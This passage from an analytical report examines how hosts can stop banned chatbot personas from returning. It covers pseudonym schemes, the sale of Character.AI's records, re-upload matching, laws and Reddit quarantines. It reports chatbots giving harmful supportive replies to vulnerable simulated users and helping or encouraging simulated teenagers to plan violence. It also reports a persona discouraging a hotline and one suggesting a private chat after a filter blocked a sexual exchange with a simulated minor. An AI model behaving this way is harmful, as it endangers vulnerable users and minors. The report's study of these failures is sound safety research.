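Ford and Strauss argue that people can escape bans because their identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. If each person could have only one pseudonym on a host, the host could enforce a ban without knowing who the person was, since it would need to know only whether it had banned them before. Gary Marx's *What's in a Name?* (1999) similarly separates a person's legal name from other kinds of identity knowledge, such as their location, their habits and symbols that nobody can trace back to them.

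Friedman and Resnick explain how this could work with an analogy to carbon paper. A creator writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with a carbon sheet, and signs the outside with their real name. An independent organisation checks that this person hasn't already had a pseudonym for the host. It then signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon copies its signature onto the paper inside. The creator takes out the paper and shows it to the host. The host never learns the creator's real name, and the organisation never sees the pseudonym. Cryptographers call the digital version a blind signature.

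A banned creator could get around this scheme by borrowing a friend's identity, though most people would be reluctant to lend one. The organisation might also guess who is behind a pseudonym that appears on the host just after someone requests one, so creators would need to wait a random time before using theirs. Somebody also still has to confirm once that each person is real and hasn't registered before. Ford and Strauss suggest doing this at "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and get one pseudonym each. That avoids identity documents, but few people would attend one just to publish a persona that takes a minute to write.

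A single lifetime pseudonym would also make wrongful bans much more serious. At present, a wrongly banned creator can start again with a new account. If that became impossible, the host would need a proper appeals process, and bans for minor violations should probably expire.

### The sale of Character.AI's user records

Another objection is that a host may use data collected for one purpose for another, or sell it. The records for sale in Character.AI's bankruptcy include private chats, IP addresses (which identify an internet connection), location data and the risk scores that the company gave to users it had flagged, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). Hong doesn't report why Character.AI collected each of these, but a host that wanted to recognise banned creators would need much the same records.

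Users had reason to expect more privacy. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" about selling chats. When users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it said it wouldn't share anything without their permission.

Smirks and Pangs, the winning bidder, was formed only a day before Character.AI chose it to open the auction. Hong reports that the agreement proposed at that stage neither required the buyer to keep existing privacy protections nor limited how it could use or pass on the data. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, reports that Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, but under pressure from the court named it as Octave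 Advisors, a New York investment firm. Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*, explains that the court has appointed an independent privacy expert to review the sale, as Oregon's attorney general had sought.

The court has not yet approved the sale. Character.AI denies that it is selling records to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company says the records are moving with the platform so that existing users can carry on, and that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards. This reasonably explains transferring the chats, but a binding limit on what the buyer can do would protect users more than a stated commitment.

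*Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the sale terms exclude under-18s' accounts, but that the states' count of those accounts covers only people who declared that they were under 18. If the company relies on the same declaration, the buyer will receive the records of minors who gave a false age.

A host can still check creators, but this is a strong reason to keep less data. It could ask for a phone number only when someone first publishes, delete it when a creator in good standing leaves, and keep a scrambled version for those it has banned. Scrambling alone is weak protection, because there are few enough phone numbers for a determined buyer to try them all. It would be safer for an independent organisation, like the one Friedman and Resnick propose, to hold the names, because a bankrupt host would then have none to sell.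 That wouldn't protect the chats, though, which a host has to store so that people can resume old conversations.

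## Recognising a re-uploaded persona

A host can also look for the returning persona instead of the returning creator, by keeping a record of every persona it deletes and comparing each new upload with those records. This doesn't require anyone's phone number or passport, and it can catch a copy uploaded by someone other than the original creator. The methods differ mainly in how much someone can change a persona before the match fails, and the table lists them roughly from least to most tolerant of changes.

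| Method | Catches | Misses | Wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Unchanged copies | Any edit | Very short texts that two people wrote independently |
| Name blocklist | Any persona under a listed name | Altered names, and people nobody has listed | Harmless personas with the same name |
| Word overlap | Light edits to a long text | Rewriting, and small edits to a short text | Corrected versions, and texts built on a common template |
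| Text embedding | The same content in new words | A persona with substantially new content | Independent personas on the same subject |
| Perceptual hash | Resized or recompressed pictures | A new picture | Anyone who uses the same popular picture |
| Links between accounts | A returning creator, even with a new persona | A stranger who copies the old one | People who share a connection or an interest |
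| Test conversations | Copies that behave like the original | Copies with a different style of reply | Unrelated personas that happen to answer alike |

### Exact copies and blocked names

A hash function turns a text or file into a short code, called a hash. Identical texts always produce the same hash, but changing even one comma produces a different one. Exact matching therefore takes little computation, its matches are rarely wrong, and it catches people who re-upload something unaltered. Digital fingerprints identified over 5,000 of Civitai's deleted models on Hugging Face, presumably because the volunteers had not changed the files.

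Exact copies also occur among user-made chatbots. In *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024) searched 785,129 chatbots from six sites, including Character.AI, and found 1,058 whose instructions were identical to another's. Only 42,544 of the chatbots had instructions of at least 50 characters that the study could compare, so 1,058 out of 785,129 is not the rate of copying. The study also doesn't show that any of the copies followed a takedown.

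A name blocklist checks only a persona's name, so it can stop both re-uploads and replacements, but people can evade it by varying the name. Xie and colleagues tested how much it helps to search for variants as well. Using an existing tool, they generated 625 variants of ten popular chatbots' names and found 28 lookalikes in a large collection of custom GPTs. With their own tool, they generated 14,520 variants and found 206 candidates, but more than half resembled a single name, "Python", which is too ordinary to suggest copying. When they extended the search to the 1,000 top-ranked chatbots, leaving out the most common names cut the matches from 5,834 to 2,871.

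Blocking a killer's full name should cause fewer false alarms than blocking "Python", because the name is more distinctive. A blocklist can still miss a killer who appears inside a persona with another title. Kieserman and colleagues found that many Character.AI creators put several characters into one persona, such as a family or a classroom.

### Overlapping words

A more tolerant method breaks each text into short overlapping sequences of words and counts how many the two texts share.

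**Jaccard similarity = sequences in both texts / sequences in either text**

Stationmaster Pell's description, "Proud of his clock, strict about luggage, kind to lost travellers", has eleven words and therefore nine three-word sequences, from "proud of his" to "to lost travellers". Suppose someone re-uploads him with "tickets" instead of "luggage". Three of the nine sequences contain the changed word. The two descriptions share the other six, and each has three of its own:

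**6 / (6 + 3 + 3) = 0.5**

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes how to remove duplicates from the text used to train language models, counts two documents as near-duplicates if their similarity score is 0.8 or above. Changing one word would put Pell below that threshold. The paper compares sequences of five letters, spaces or punctuation marks, so a small change lowers the score less, but Pell would still score only 0.69.

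In a 500-word definition, the same edit would leave 495 of the 498 three-word sequences intact, for a score of 0.99. A text needs at least 29 words to keep a score of 0.8 after someone replaces one word in the middle. Some systems need even longer texts. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compares sequences of 13 tokens, about the length of Pell's whole description.

Comparing each of 300,000 daily uploads with each of a million deleted personas would take 300 billion comparisons a day. A technique called MinHash avoids most of them. A program gives each sequence in a text a scrambled number and keeps only the smallest, then repeats this with different ways of scrambling. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* uses 112 ways, so each text ends up with 112 numbers. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of the 112 numbers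 that match estimates that similarity.

The program then splits the 112 numbers into 14 groups of eight. It examines a pair of texts further only if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) gives the chance of this for two texts with similarity *s*, where *r* is the size of each group and *b* the number of groups:

**1 − (1 − s^r)^b**

With groups of eight, the program has a 92% chance of further examining a pair with a similarity of 0.8, but only a 5% chance of further examining a pair with a similarity of 0.5. It can therefore skip nearly all unrelated pairs, though it will miss a few real copies.

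Matching that tolerates small changes can find many more duplicates. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applied exact matching and MinHash to 13,197 messages that people had typed to chatbots. Exact matching identified 5.81% as duplicates, while MinHash identified 31.32%, even with a strict threshold of 0.9. The comparison doesn't show how many of the extra matches a person would also call copies.

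Two persona descriptions can also have nearly the same wording but opposite meanings. For example, the creator of a dieting persona that was taken down might correct it by inserting "never" before "encourages the user to skip meals". A host that blocked every near-match would reject the corrected version and punish a creator who had understood the explanation for the takedown.

### When there is hardly any text to match

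Only a third of the personas in Lee and Joseph's crawl had a long description, so many are closer in length to Pell's description than to 500 words. A host can also compare greetings, but a greeting can be a single line.

Very short texts also cause false matches. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) compared the instructions of custom GPTs by different developers and found more than 414 pairs that scored above 0.9 on one measure of shared text. Many GPTs had instructions only a few letters long, which produced high scores without copying. Only 12 pairs scored above 0.95 on all three of the paper's measures. Xie and colleagues excluded instructions shorter than 50 characters for a similar reason.

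A persona with little text has to be identified by its name and picture. A persona of a notorious killer, for example, might consist of his name, a news photograph and the greeting "Hello". Two strangers could easily make the same one, so a match wouldn't show whether the original creator had re-uploaded it or someone else had made a new one. The host may not need to know this if it is only deciding whether to delete the persona, but it shouldn't treat the match as proof that a banned creator has returned.

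### When a language model rewrites the text

A user can also re-upload a persona in different words. Pell's description might become "Adores his station clock, won't bend on oversized bags and looks after passengers who have gone astray." The new version has the same meaning but shares no three-word sequence with the old one, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.

Thoroughly rewording a long persona definition by hand would take hours. A language model can do it in seconds while preserving the meaning. Different wording is therefore now much weaker evidence that someone wrote a persona independently.

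A text embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, meant to capture what the two versions have in common. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Xie and colleagues computed embeddings for the instructions of 12,048 chatbots and found that 2,113 (17.5%) scored above 0.95 out of 1 in similarity to another chatbot's instructions. A method that counts single-letter edits flagged 3.8% of a larger group. This gap overstates the advantage of embeddings, because the two groups differed and only the embedding search included identical texts.

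The paper doesn't report how many of the chatbots it matched by embedding were real copies. On one site, FlowGPT, a third of the chatbots compared this way matched another, but some may just have been written for the same task. The main weakness of embeddings for personas is that two people who independently write a jealous mafia husband will produce text with similar meanings, and a site full of romance may have thousands of such characters.

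Embeddings may be more useful for following personas between sites. Xie and colleagues found 13 groups of chatbots with identical instructions on more than one site, and 40 groups when they compared the instructions by meaning. The difference suggests some people alter a chatbot before publishing it elsewhere, though some of the matches could be separate chatbots on the same subject.

### Pictures, accounts and behaviour

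A perceptual hash summarises how a picture looks, so a resized or recompressed copy gets the same hash or a very similar one. *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (2024) used this method to look for ChatGPT plugins, a type of add-on, that had reappeared as custom GPTs after OpenAI closed its plugin store. The researchers compared the icons of the two and, after further checks, concluded that 417 of 1,038 plugins were still available as GPTs. These developers had no reason to hide, but someone re-uploading a banned persona can avoid a match by choosing another picture. A perceptual hash would also flag every harmless persona that uses the same film still as a banned one.

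A host can instead compare creators. Niverthi and colleagues could usually pick a returning Wikipedia editor's old account out of a short list. Comparing creators is the only method in the table that could connect a banned creator with a persona on a new subject, but it can't find a copy that somebody else uploads.

The most tolerant method compares what the chatbots say rather than their definitions. A copied definition seems to produce similar behaviour. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* rebuilt 50 custom GPTs from their extracted instructions and asked each copy and its original the same questions. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning, two replies from the same original averaged 0.825, while a reply from the copy and one from the original averaged 0.814.

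Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, developed this idea into a test. They asked an original chatbot each question three times and averaged the embeddings of its answers, then did the same with a suspected copy and an unrelated chatbot. For each question, they checked whether the suspected copy's answers were closer to the original's than the unrelated chatbot's were. The AUC was 0.876 when the suspected copy ran on the same model as the original and 0.725 when it ran on a different one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

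Rewriting the instructions had little effect on the test's performance. After a language model had completely rewritten them, the AUC was still at least 0.889 on all six tasks in that experiment. But a small change to the style of reply reduced the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547 on a task with short answers. Chen and colleagues tested single answers to questions in subjects such as medicine and maths, so the results may not carry over to long role-plays.

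The paper's rule for reaching a verdict also looks too lenient. It counts a chatbot as a copy if it passes more than half of 25 questions. Copies pass 78.6% of questions, so if the questions are independent, the rule catches over 99.9% of copies. The paper gives no false positive rate, but it assumes that an unrelated chatbot comes out about level with the baseline, which would mean passing roughly half the questions. The rule would then wrongly flag about half of all unrelated chatbots. Requiring at least 20 passes out of 25 would cut that to about 0.2%, but would catch only about 55% of copies.

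Testing one upload takes 75 replies, three to each of 25 questions, so a host that tested 300,000 uploads a day would have to generate 22.5 million replies daily. Chen and colleagues recommend the test only for confirming an existing suspicion, and it would suit a moderator who already has two personas to compare.

### Why rare re-uploads produce false alarms

Re-uploads, like returning creators, are rare, so even a fairly accurate method can be wrong about most of the personas it flags. In an invented example, creators upload 300,000 personas a day, of which 300 are re-uploads, and the host's software catches 90% of the re-uploads. Precision, the share of flagged personas that are re-uploads, then depends on how often the software flags the other 299,700.

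| Other personas wrongly flagged | Re-uploads caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 270 | 2,997 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 270 | 300 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 270 | 30 | 90% |

If the software wrongly flagged 1% of innocent personas, automatic deletion would remove eleven of them for every re-upload. But the software would still be very useful for choosing which personas moderators review. Seven moderators could spend a minute on each of the 3,267 flagged personas in one eight-hour shift, while checking every upload would take hundreds of moderators.

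A host could reduce false alarms by requiring two kinds of match, such as text and picture. Suppose each method catches 90% of re-uploads and wrongly flags 1% of other personas, and their mistakes are independent. Requiring both would then catch 81% of re-uploads and wrongly flag 0.01% of other personas. If 1 in 1,000 personas is a re-upload, 89% of those flagged would be re-uploads. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because fans of the same series tend to use similar words and the same pictures.

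False alarms also increase as the host deletes more personas. If an innocent upload has a one in ten million chance of matching any particular deleted persona, it has about a 1% chance of matching at least one on a list of 100,000. A host should therefore keep only harmful personas on the list and take off any it deleted by mistake.

A filter that catches 90% of re-uploads may stop fewer than 90% of the people who make them, because they can keep trying. If each version has an independent 10% chance of getting through, someone who submits ten different versions has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Limiting how often a new account can publish would help, as would looking more closely at anyone whose uploads have already matched several times.

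### Shared lists for images and videos

Companies already share hashes of some harmful images and videos, so that others can block a file one company has identified. The best-known test came in March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed part of the attack on Facebook. Facebook said it removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of those during upload. Companies also shared hashes of more than 800 visibly different versions through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism.

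Of the copies it found, Facebook stopped roughly 80% before anyone could watch them, and the other 300,000 or so got through at first. These figures exclude any copies Facebook never found. They show that matching can prevent a great deal of re-uploading even when many people are altering the file, but that the list of files to match against needs constant updating.

Britain's online-safety regulator, Ofcom, wants more sites to use hash lists to detect intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) says the evidence suggests that hash matching is effective, and recommends a list at least as good as the leading one, StopNCII.org's. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) includes precautions against false alarms, such as having a person review the first match with any unverified hash and having providers check the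 balance between missed images and false alarms at least every six months. Ofcom expected the measure to take effect in autumn 2026.

No equivalent list appears to exist for personas, probably in part because hosts disagree about what belongs on it. An intimate image shared without consent is harmful on any site, but one host may ban a violent romance persona that another welcomes. Hosts also store personas in different formats, and a text hash is much easier to evade than a perceptual hash of a picture.

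A narrower list might still work if hosts shared perceptual hashes of the pictures on personas that sexualise children or imitate murder victims, along with MinHash numbers for the longer definitions. Several hosts could then remove a persona at the same time, much as British internet providers blocked 53 piracy sites together. The list wouldn't help with hosts that refused to take part, and the site where Graphika found most of the personas sexualising minors might well be one of them. Somebody would also have to protect the list, particularly if it named dead children whose families had complained.

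### Legal duties to keep removed material down

Most laws that require companies to look for copies apply to pictures, not text. One exception comes from a case about a Facebook comment that insulted an Austrian politician. In *Judgment in Case C-18/18 Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national courts can order a host to remove text identical to something already found illegal. They can also order it to remove equivalent text, but only if the message is essentially unchanged and the host can recognise it without making its own legal assessment.

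The ruling could apply to the text of a persona. If a court found that a persona's greeting defamed someone, it could order the host to remove exact copies and probably lightly edited ones. Recognising a thorough rewrite might require the kind of assessment that hosts needn't make under the ruling. The ruling also doesn't allow courts to demand general monitoring of everything users upload, and it doesn't cover personas that are harmful but legal.

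A newer European ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), could go further. It requires online marketplaces to identify adverts containing sensitive personal data before publication, then check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. The law firm Linklaters notes that marketplaces must also take steps to stop others copying such adverts to different sites. A persona isn't an advert, so it is unclear whether the ruling covers persona hosts. If it did, a host might need to check for consent before publishing a sexual persona of a real person, which would catch first uploads as well as copies.

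The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image published without consent, and requires them to make reasonable efforts to remove "any known identical copies". According to Mondaq, enforcement began on 19 May 2026. The law doesn't apply to a persona's text. It could apply to a persona's picture, but "identical" seems to exclude even slightly altered copies, and the law doesn't expressly require platforms to block future uploads. Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) says courts might disagree about whether the removal rules cover AI-generated images.

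Britain has gone further on images. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that the Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, requires companies to remove such images within 48 hours and prevent their re-upload. This requirement, too, covers only images. The main British law for text is the Online Safety Act of 2023, and its application to personas is disputed.

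In its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), prompted partly by the personas of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, Ofcom says the Online Safety Act covers sites where users make chatbots for others. It treats any text those chatbots produce as user-generated content. Rei-Anderson (2026) doubts this in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, because the Act defines such content as something other users may encounter, and a private chat has only one user. The objection seems strong for the chatbot's replies but weaker for its name, picture and greeting, which the creator publishes for everyone.

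Even on its own reading of the rules, Ofcom asks hosts in the letter to remove illegal material swiftly once they identify it. It does not ask them to search for later copies. A persona of a murdered teenager may also be cruel without being illegal. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports that the Act also lets ministers make regulations about illegal AI-generated content, so the government may yet change the rules.

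| Law or ruling | Duty concerning copies | A persona's text | A persona's picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ruling on Facebook, 2019 | Remove identical and some equivalent material, if a court orders it | Yes, if a court has found it illegal | Probably, on the same condition |
| Take It Down Act, US | Remove known identical copies | No | Intimate images only |
| Crime and Policing Act, UK | Prevent re-upload | No | Intimate images only |
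| Online Safety Act, UK, as Ofcom's letter reads it | Remove illegal material once identified | Yes, if illegal | Yes, if illegal |

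## Limiting reach and replies instead of deleting

Account checks and matching software are both meant to keep a deleted persona from coming back. A host can also leave a harmful persona up but make it harder to find, or filter the model's replies when it plays the persona. Neither of these options has to depend on recognising every copy.

### Reddit's quarantines

The best evidence on hiding comes from Reddit, which sometimes quarantines a forum instead of banning it. A quarantined forum disappears from search results, recommendations and the page of popular posts. Members can still post, and anyone with the address can visit after clicking through a warning that the content is highly offensive.

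Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, studied Reddit's quarantines of r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum, in September 2018 and r/The_Donald in June 2019. The forums had over 250,000 and 750,000 subscribers respectively. The researchers estimated the immediate change in activity at each quarantine, allowing for the trend over the previous six months. They did the same for 100 other forums that each community's members used.

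| Change at the quarantine | r/TheRedPill | r/The_Donald |
|---|---|---|
| New people posting | −79.5% | −58.2% |
| All posts | −52.4% | +3.7% (not unusual among the comparison forums) |
| Use of misogynistic or racist words | No significant change | No significant change |

There was no sign that the warning made the forums more popular, though some people had expected it to. The quarantines seem to have kept newcomers out without changing how members talked.

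The effect on newcomers may be smaller than the table suggests, because their numbers also fell in the comparison forums, by an average of 32% in one set and 41% in the other. Chandrasekharan and colleagues think the quarantines probably caused some of this decline, since the forums shared members. But if newcomers were becoming scarcer in that part of Reddit for some other reason, the quarantine itself would have cut newcomers to r/The_Donald by only about 29% to 39%, since their numbers fell to 42% of the earlier level there and to 59% to 68% in the comparison forums. The same correction gives a cut of 65% to 70% for r/TheRedPill.

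Trujillo and Cresci (2022), in *Make Reddit Great Again*, compared the number of comments on r/The_Donald in the 30 weeks after its quarantine with a forecast based on the 30 weeks before. The total was 10.7% below the forecast. The 2,239 most committed members, who had posted every week before the quarantine, wrote 27% fewer comments than expected. The two studies probably disagree about total posting because people wrote a burst of posts about the quarantine in its first two days, which affects an estimate of the immediate jump more than a 30-week average.

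Committed members' comments became less toxic at first, but after about six months they were more toxic than before. Trujillo and Cresci conclude that the quarantine made the forum more toxic in the long run. Their forecast gives this only weak support, because toxicity was already rising before the quarantine. Over the 30 weeks, 12.6% of these members' comments were severely toxic, compared with a forecast of 13.6%. The later rise was steeper than the earlier one, so the quarantine might have done harm eventually. A longer comparison is impossible because Reddit stopped most members from starting new threads after eight months.

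The committed members also wrote 17.9% fewer comments than expected elsewhere on Reddit, so they hadn't just moved to its other forums. They don't seem to have looked for help either. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements* (2025) found no substantial evidence that quarantining r/TheRedPill and two similar forums sent people to r/exredpill, a forum for people leaving such movements.

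### Why raw counts can't show the effect

*The Big Ban Theory*, the dataset of Reddit's moderation measures, also covers quarantines. Comparing its counts of active users with those from forums that Reddit never quarantined shows that the counts are weaker evidence than they first appear.

| Forum | Measure | Users in the 3 months before | Users in the 3 months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
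| r/Braincels (incels) | Quarantine | 7,414 | 2,397 | −68% |
| r/TheRedPill | Quarantine | 1,209 | 674 | −44% |
| r/The_Donald | Quarantine | 22,410 | 17,134 | −24% |
| r/science | Removal of some posts | 5,028 | 3,749 | −25% |
| r/Ask_Reddit | Removal of some posts | 273,792 | 217,978 | −20% |

Cerulli and colleagues included only people who had posted in the forum at least ten times in the three months before the measure. The number of users therefore cannot rise, and some would have stopped posting anyway. r/science lost a slightly larger share of its users than r/The_Donald did, so these counts are no evidence that the quarantine drove anyone away.

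The fall in r/Braincels is probably too large to be ordinary turnover, but without a control group nobody can tell how much of it the quarantine caused. The counts also leave out newcomers, the group that quarantines seem to affect most.

### Hiding a persona

If personas work like forums, hiding one should mainly protect people who would otherwise come across it by chance, for example through a homepage recommendation. Hiding does little to stop people who already have a chat open, and nothing to stop a group that shares an unlisted persona by link.

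A host would also want to know whether to add a warning page or just remove the persona from search. Reddit did both at once, so Chandrasekharan and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the two measures.

Quarantines might make a community more extreme by isolating it. This worry hardly applies to personas, because a private chat has no onlookers to begin with. Some indirect evidence for it comes from a conspiracy community on Reddit that suddenly became more visible when Jeffrey Epstein died. *Effects of Algorithmic Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (2025) found that its core users' posts became much less toxic that day and stayed less toxic for months. The news also changed what they were talking about, so the new audience may not have been the cause.

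A bigger problem for personas is that a creator who notices that one is hidden can publish a copy, which starts out visible. The host could avoid chasing copies by recommending a persona only after someone has reviewed it. In Lee and Joseph's crawl, about 48,000 personas accounted for over 80% of all interactions. Reviewing that many for one minute each would take 800 hours, or 100 eight-hour shifts. The whole site is several times larger than the crawl, so reviewing its most-used personas would take longer, but still far less time than reading every upload. The drawback is that new creators would wait longer for an audience.

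### Harmful replies from ordinary personas

A reply filter checks the conversation rather than the persona's definition, so rewriting the definition to avoid a match doesn't bypass it. As long as the model runs on the host's servers, the host can pass every reply through the same filter, whether the persona is public, private or re-uploaded under a new name.

A filter can also catch harmful replies from personas that nobody would think of deleting, and such replies seem to be common. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested the companion app Replika and Character.AI with nine simulated users, which the paper calls "personas". A language model played people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and a man from the incel community. Each simulated user made small talk for 40 exchanges,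 then moved to risky subjects such as self-harm, skipping meals or violent fantasies.

On Character.AI, the researchers used two neutral personas, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, and deliberately avoided ones with names like "Alice the Bully". Even so, 35.7% of the replies in 1,586 exchanges were harmful, compared with 15.2% in 1,674 exchanges on Replika.

Most of the harmful replies were friendly. When a simulated user with an eating disorder planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika promised its support. On Character.AI, 60.3% of personas' supportive replies to simulated users' dangerous plans were harmful. A filter for violent or sexual words would miss many harmful replies, because a sentence like "I'll support you" is harmful only in response to certain messages.

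These percentages are rough. Another language model, GPT-5, labeled which replies were harmful, and its labels matched human judgment on 86.8% of 250 Replika exchanges. With 13.2% of the labels wrong, Replika's true rate could be from 2% to 28%, depending on the direction of the mistakes. If GPT-5 was equally accurate on Character.AI, the true rate there is about 23% to 49%, which is bad even at the low end. The simulated users also deliberately steered towards danger, so ordinary chats should contain a much smaller share of harmful replies. The researchers tested no harmful personas on Character.AI, so the study can't show how much worse those would be.

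In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a second test, which examined whether chatbots help with violence. Testers posed as 13-year-old boys on ten popular chatbots, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They collected more than 700 replies, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

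Character.AI helped with requests about targets and weapons 83.3% of the time. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports higher rates for Perplexity (100%) and Meta AI (97%), although Futurism calls Character.AI the worst offender. Character.AI stood out for actively encouraging violence, which it did in seven cases.

Perplexity and Meta AI are general assistants, so their results can't be blamed on a creator's persona. But Anthropic's Claude refused most requests, and Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU website, presents this as proof that effective safeguards are technically possible. That seems right for a general assistant, but a persona host has a harder job because it also has to let a fictional villain make threats. A chatbot that refused every request would do very well on a test like this one, even though it couldn't be used to write a crime story.

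### Where reply filters fail

Some personas are harmful because of who they portray. In March 2026, Futurism found personas of the Columbine killers, one of which described itself as "full of love". A reply filter might flag nothing from that persona, or from a cheerful persona of a murdered child. The child's family would object to the name and picture, which the filter doesn't check.

Filters can also miss the conversations they are meant to stop. In late 2024, Harrison Dupré found Character.AI personas whose descriptions mentioned "suicide prevention" but that drew users into role-plays romanticising suicide. One persona discouraged her from contacting a real hotline.

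Blocking a single message may not be enough either. Brinsa's blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a bankruptcy filing about a researcher who posed as a 12-year-old on Character.AI. After the company's filter blocked a message in a sexual exchange, the persona continued and suggested moving to a private chat. A host could instead end the conversation when its filter blocks such a message.

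Reply filters can also block lawful fiction by mistake. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens, but an invented example shows why it could be common. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 chats turn harmful, and a filter stops 80% of those while wrongly interrupting 5% of the others. It would stop 160 harmful chats and interrupt 490 harmless ones, so about three out of four interruptions would be mistakes. Many of the people affected would presumably be adults writing horror, crime or dark romance. A host could interrupt fewer of them by filtering less strictly for verified adults than for minors.

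A host's filter also has no effect on someone who downloads the persona and runs it with a model on their own computer.

### Three remedies for one persona

A hypothetical strict diet coach persona has 1,000 chats a day, 400 with first-time users and 600 with regulars. It encourages dangerous dieting in half of the chats, and the host takes 20 days to find the persona.

If the host deletes the persona, it returns after five days with 30% of its audience, and the cycle repeats as in the earlier model. If the host hides it, the number of first-time users falls by 70%, roughly midway between the two Reddit estimates, and its creator doesn't publish a copy. The regulars stay at first, but fewer newcomers replace them as they lose interest, so regulars' chats eventually fall by 70% too. The reply filter from the previous example, which stops 80% of harmful chats, runs from the first day.

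| Response | Chats a day | Harmful chats a day | Harmful chats in the first 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Deletion | 240 | 120 | 10,000 |
| Hiding, at first | 720 | 360 | 10,000 |
| Hiding, in the long run | 300 | 150 | 10,000 |
| Reply filter | 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Deletion and reply filter | 240 | 24 | 2,000 |

The filter's biggest advantage is that it works before anyone finds the persona. Its long-run advantage over deletion is small and depends on its accuracy. If it stopped less than 76% of the harmful chats, deletion would do better after the first 20 days. But if the whole audience came back after the deletion, there would be 400 harmful chats a day, and deletion would do much worse.

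The ranking depends on the persona. If it imitates a murdered child, every chat with it might count as harmful, and the filter would achieve nothing. Deletion would cut harmful chats from 1,000 a day to 240, and hiding would eventually cut them to 300. For a private persona, hiding is pointless and deletion is hard because nobody will report it, so only the filter is likely to help.

The filter is clearly the better choice for the jealous husband from a romance novel if only 5% of his 1,000 daily chats are harmful. Deletion leaves 12 harmful chats a day and eliminates 722 harmless ones, while the filter leaves 10 and interrupts about 48 harmless ones.

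But filters may push more people to other hosts than deletion does, because someone who dislikes the filter will meet it in every persona on the site. If a quarter of the diet coach's 400 blocked chats move to an unfiltered host and do twice as much harm there, they add the equivalent of 200 harmful chats a day to the 100 that the filter misses. The total of 300 is still better than 500.
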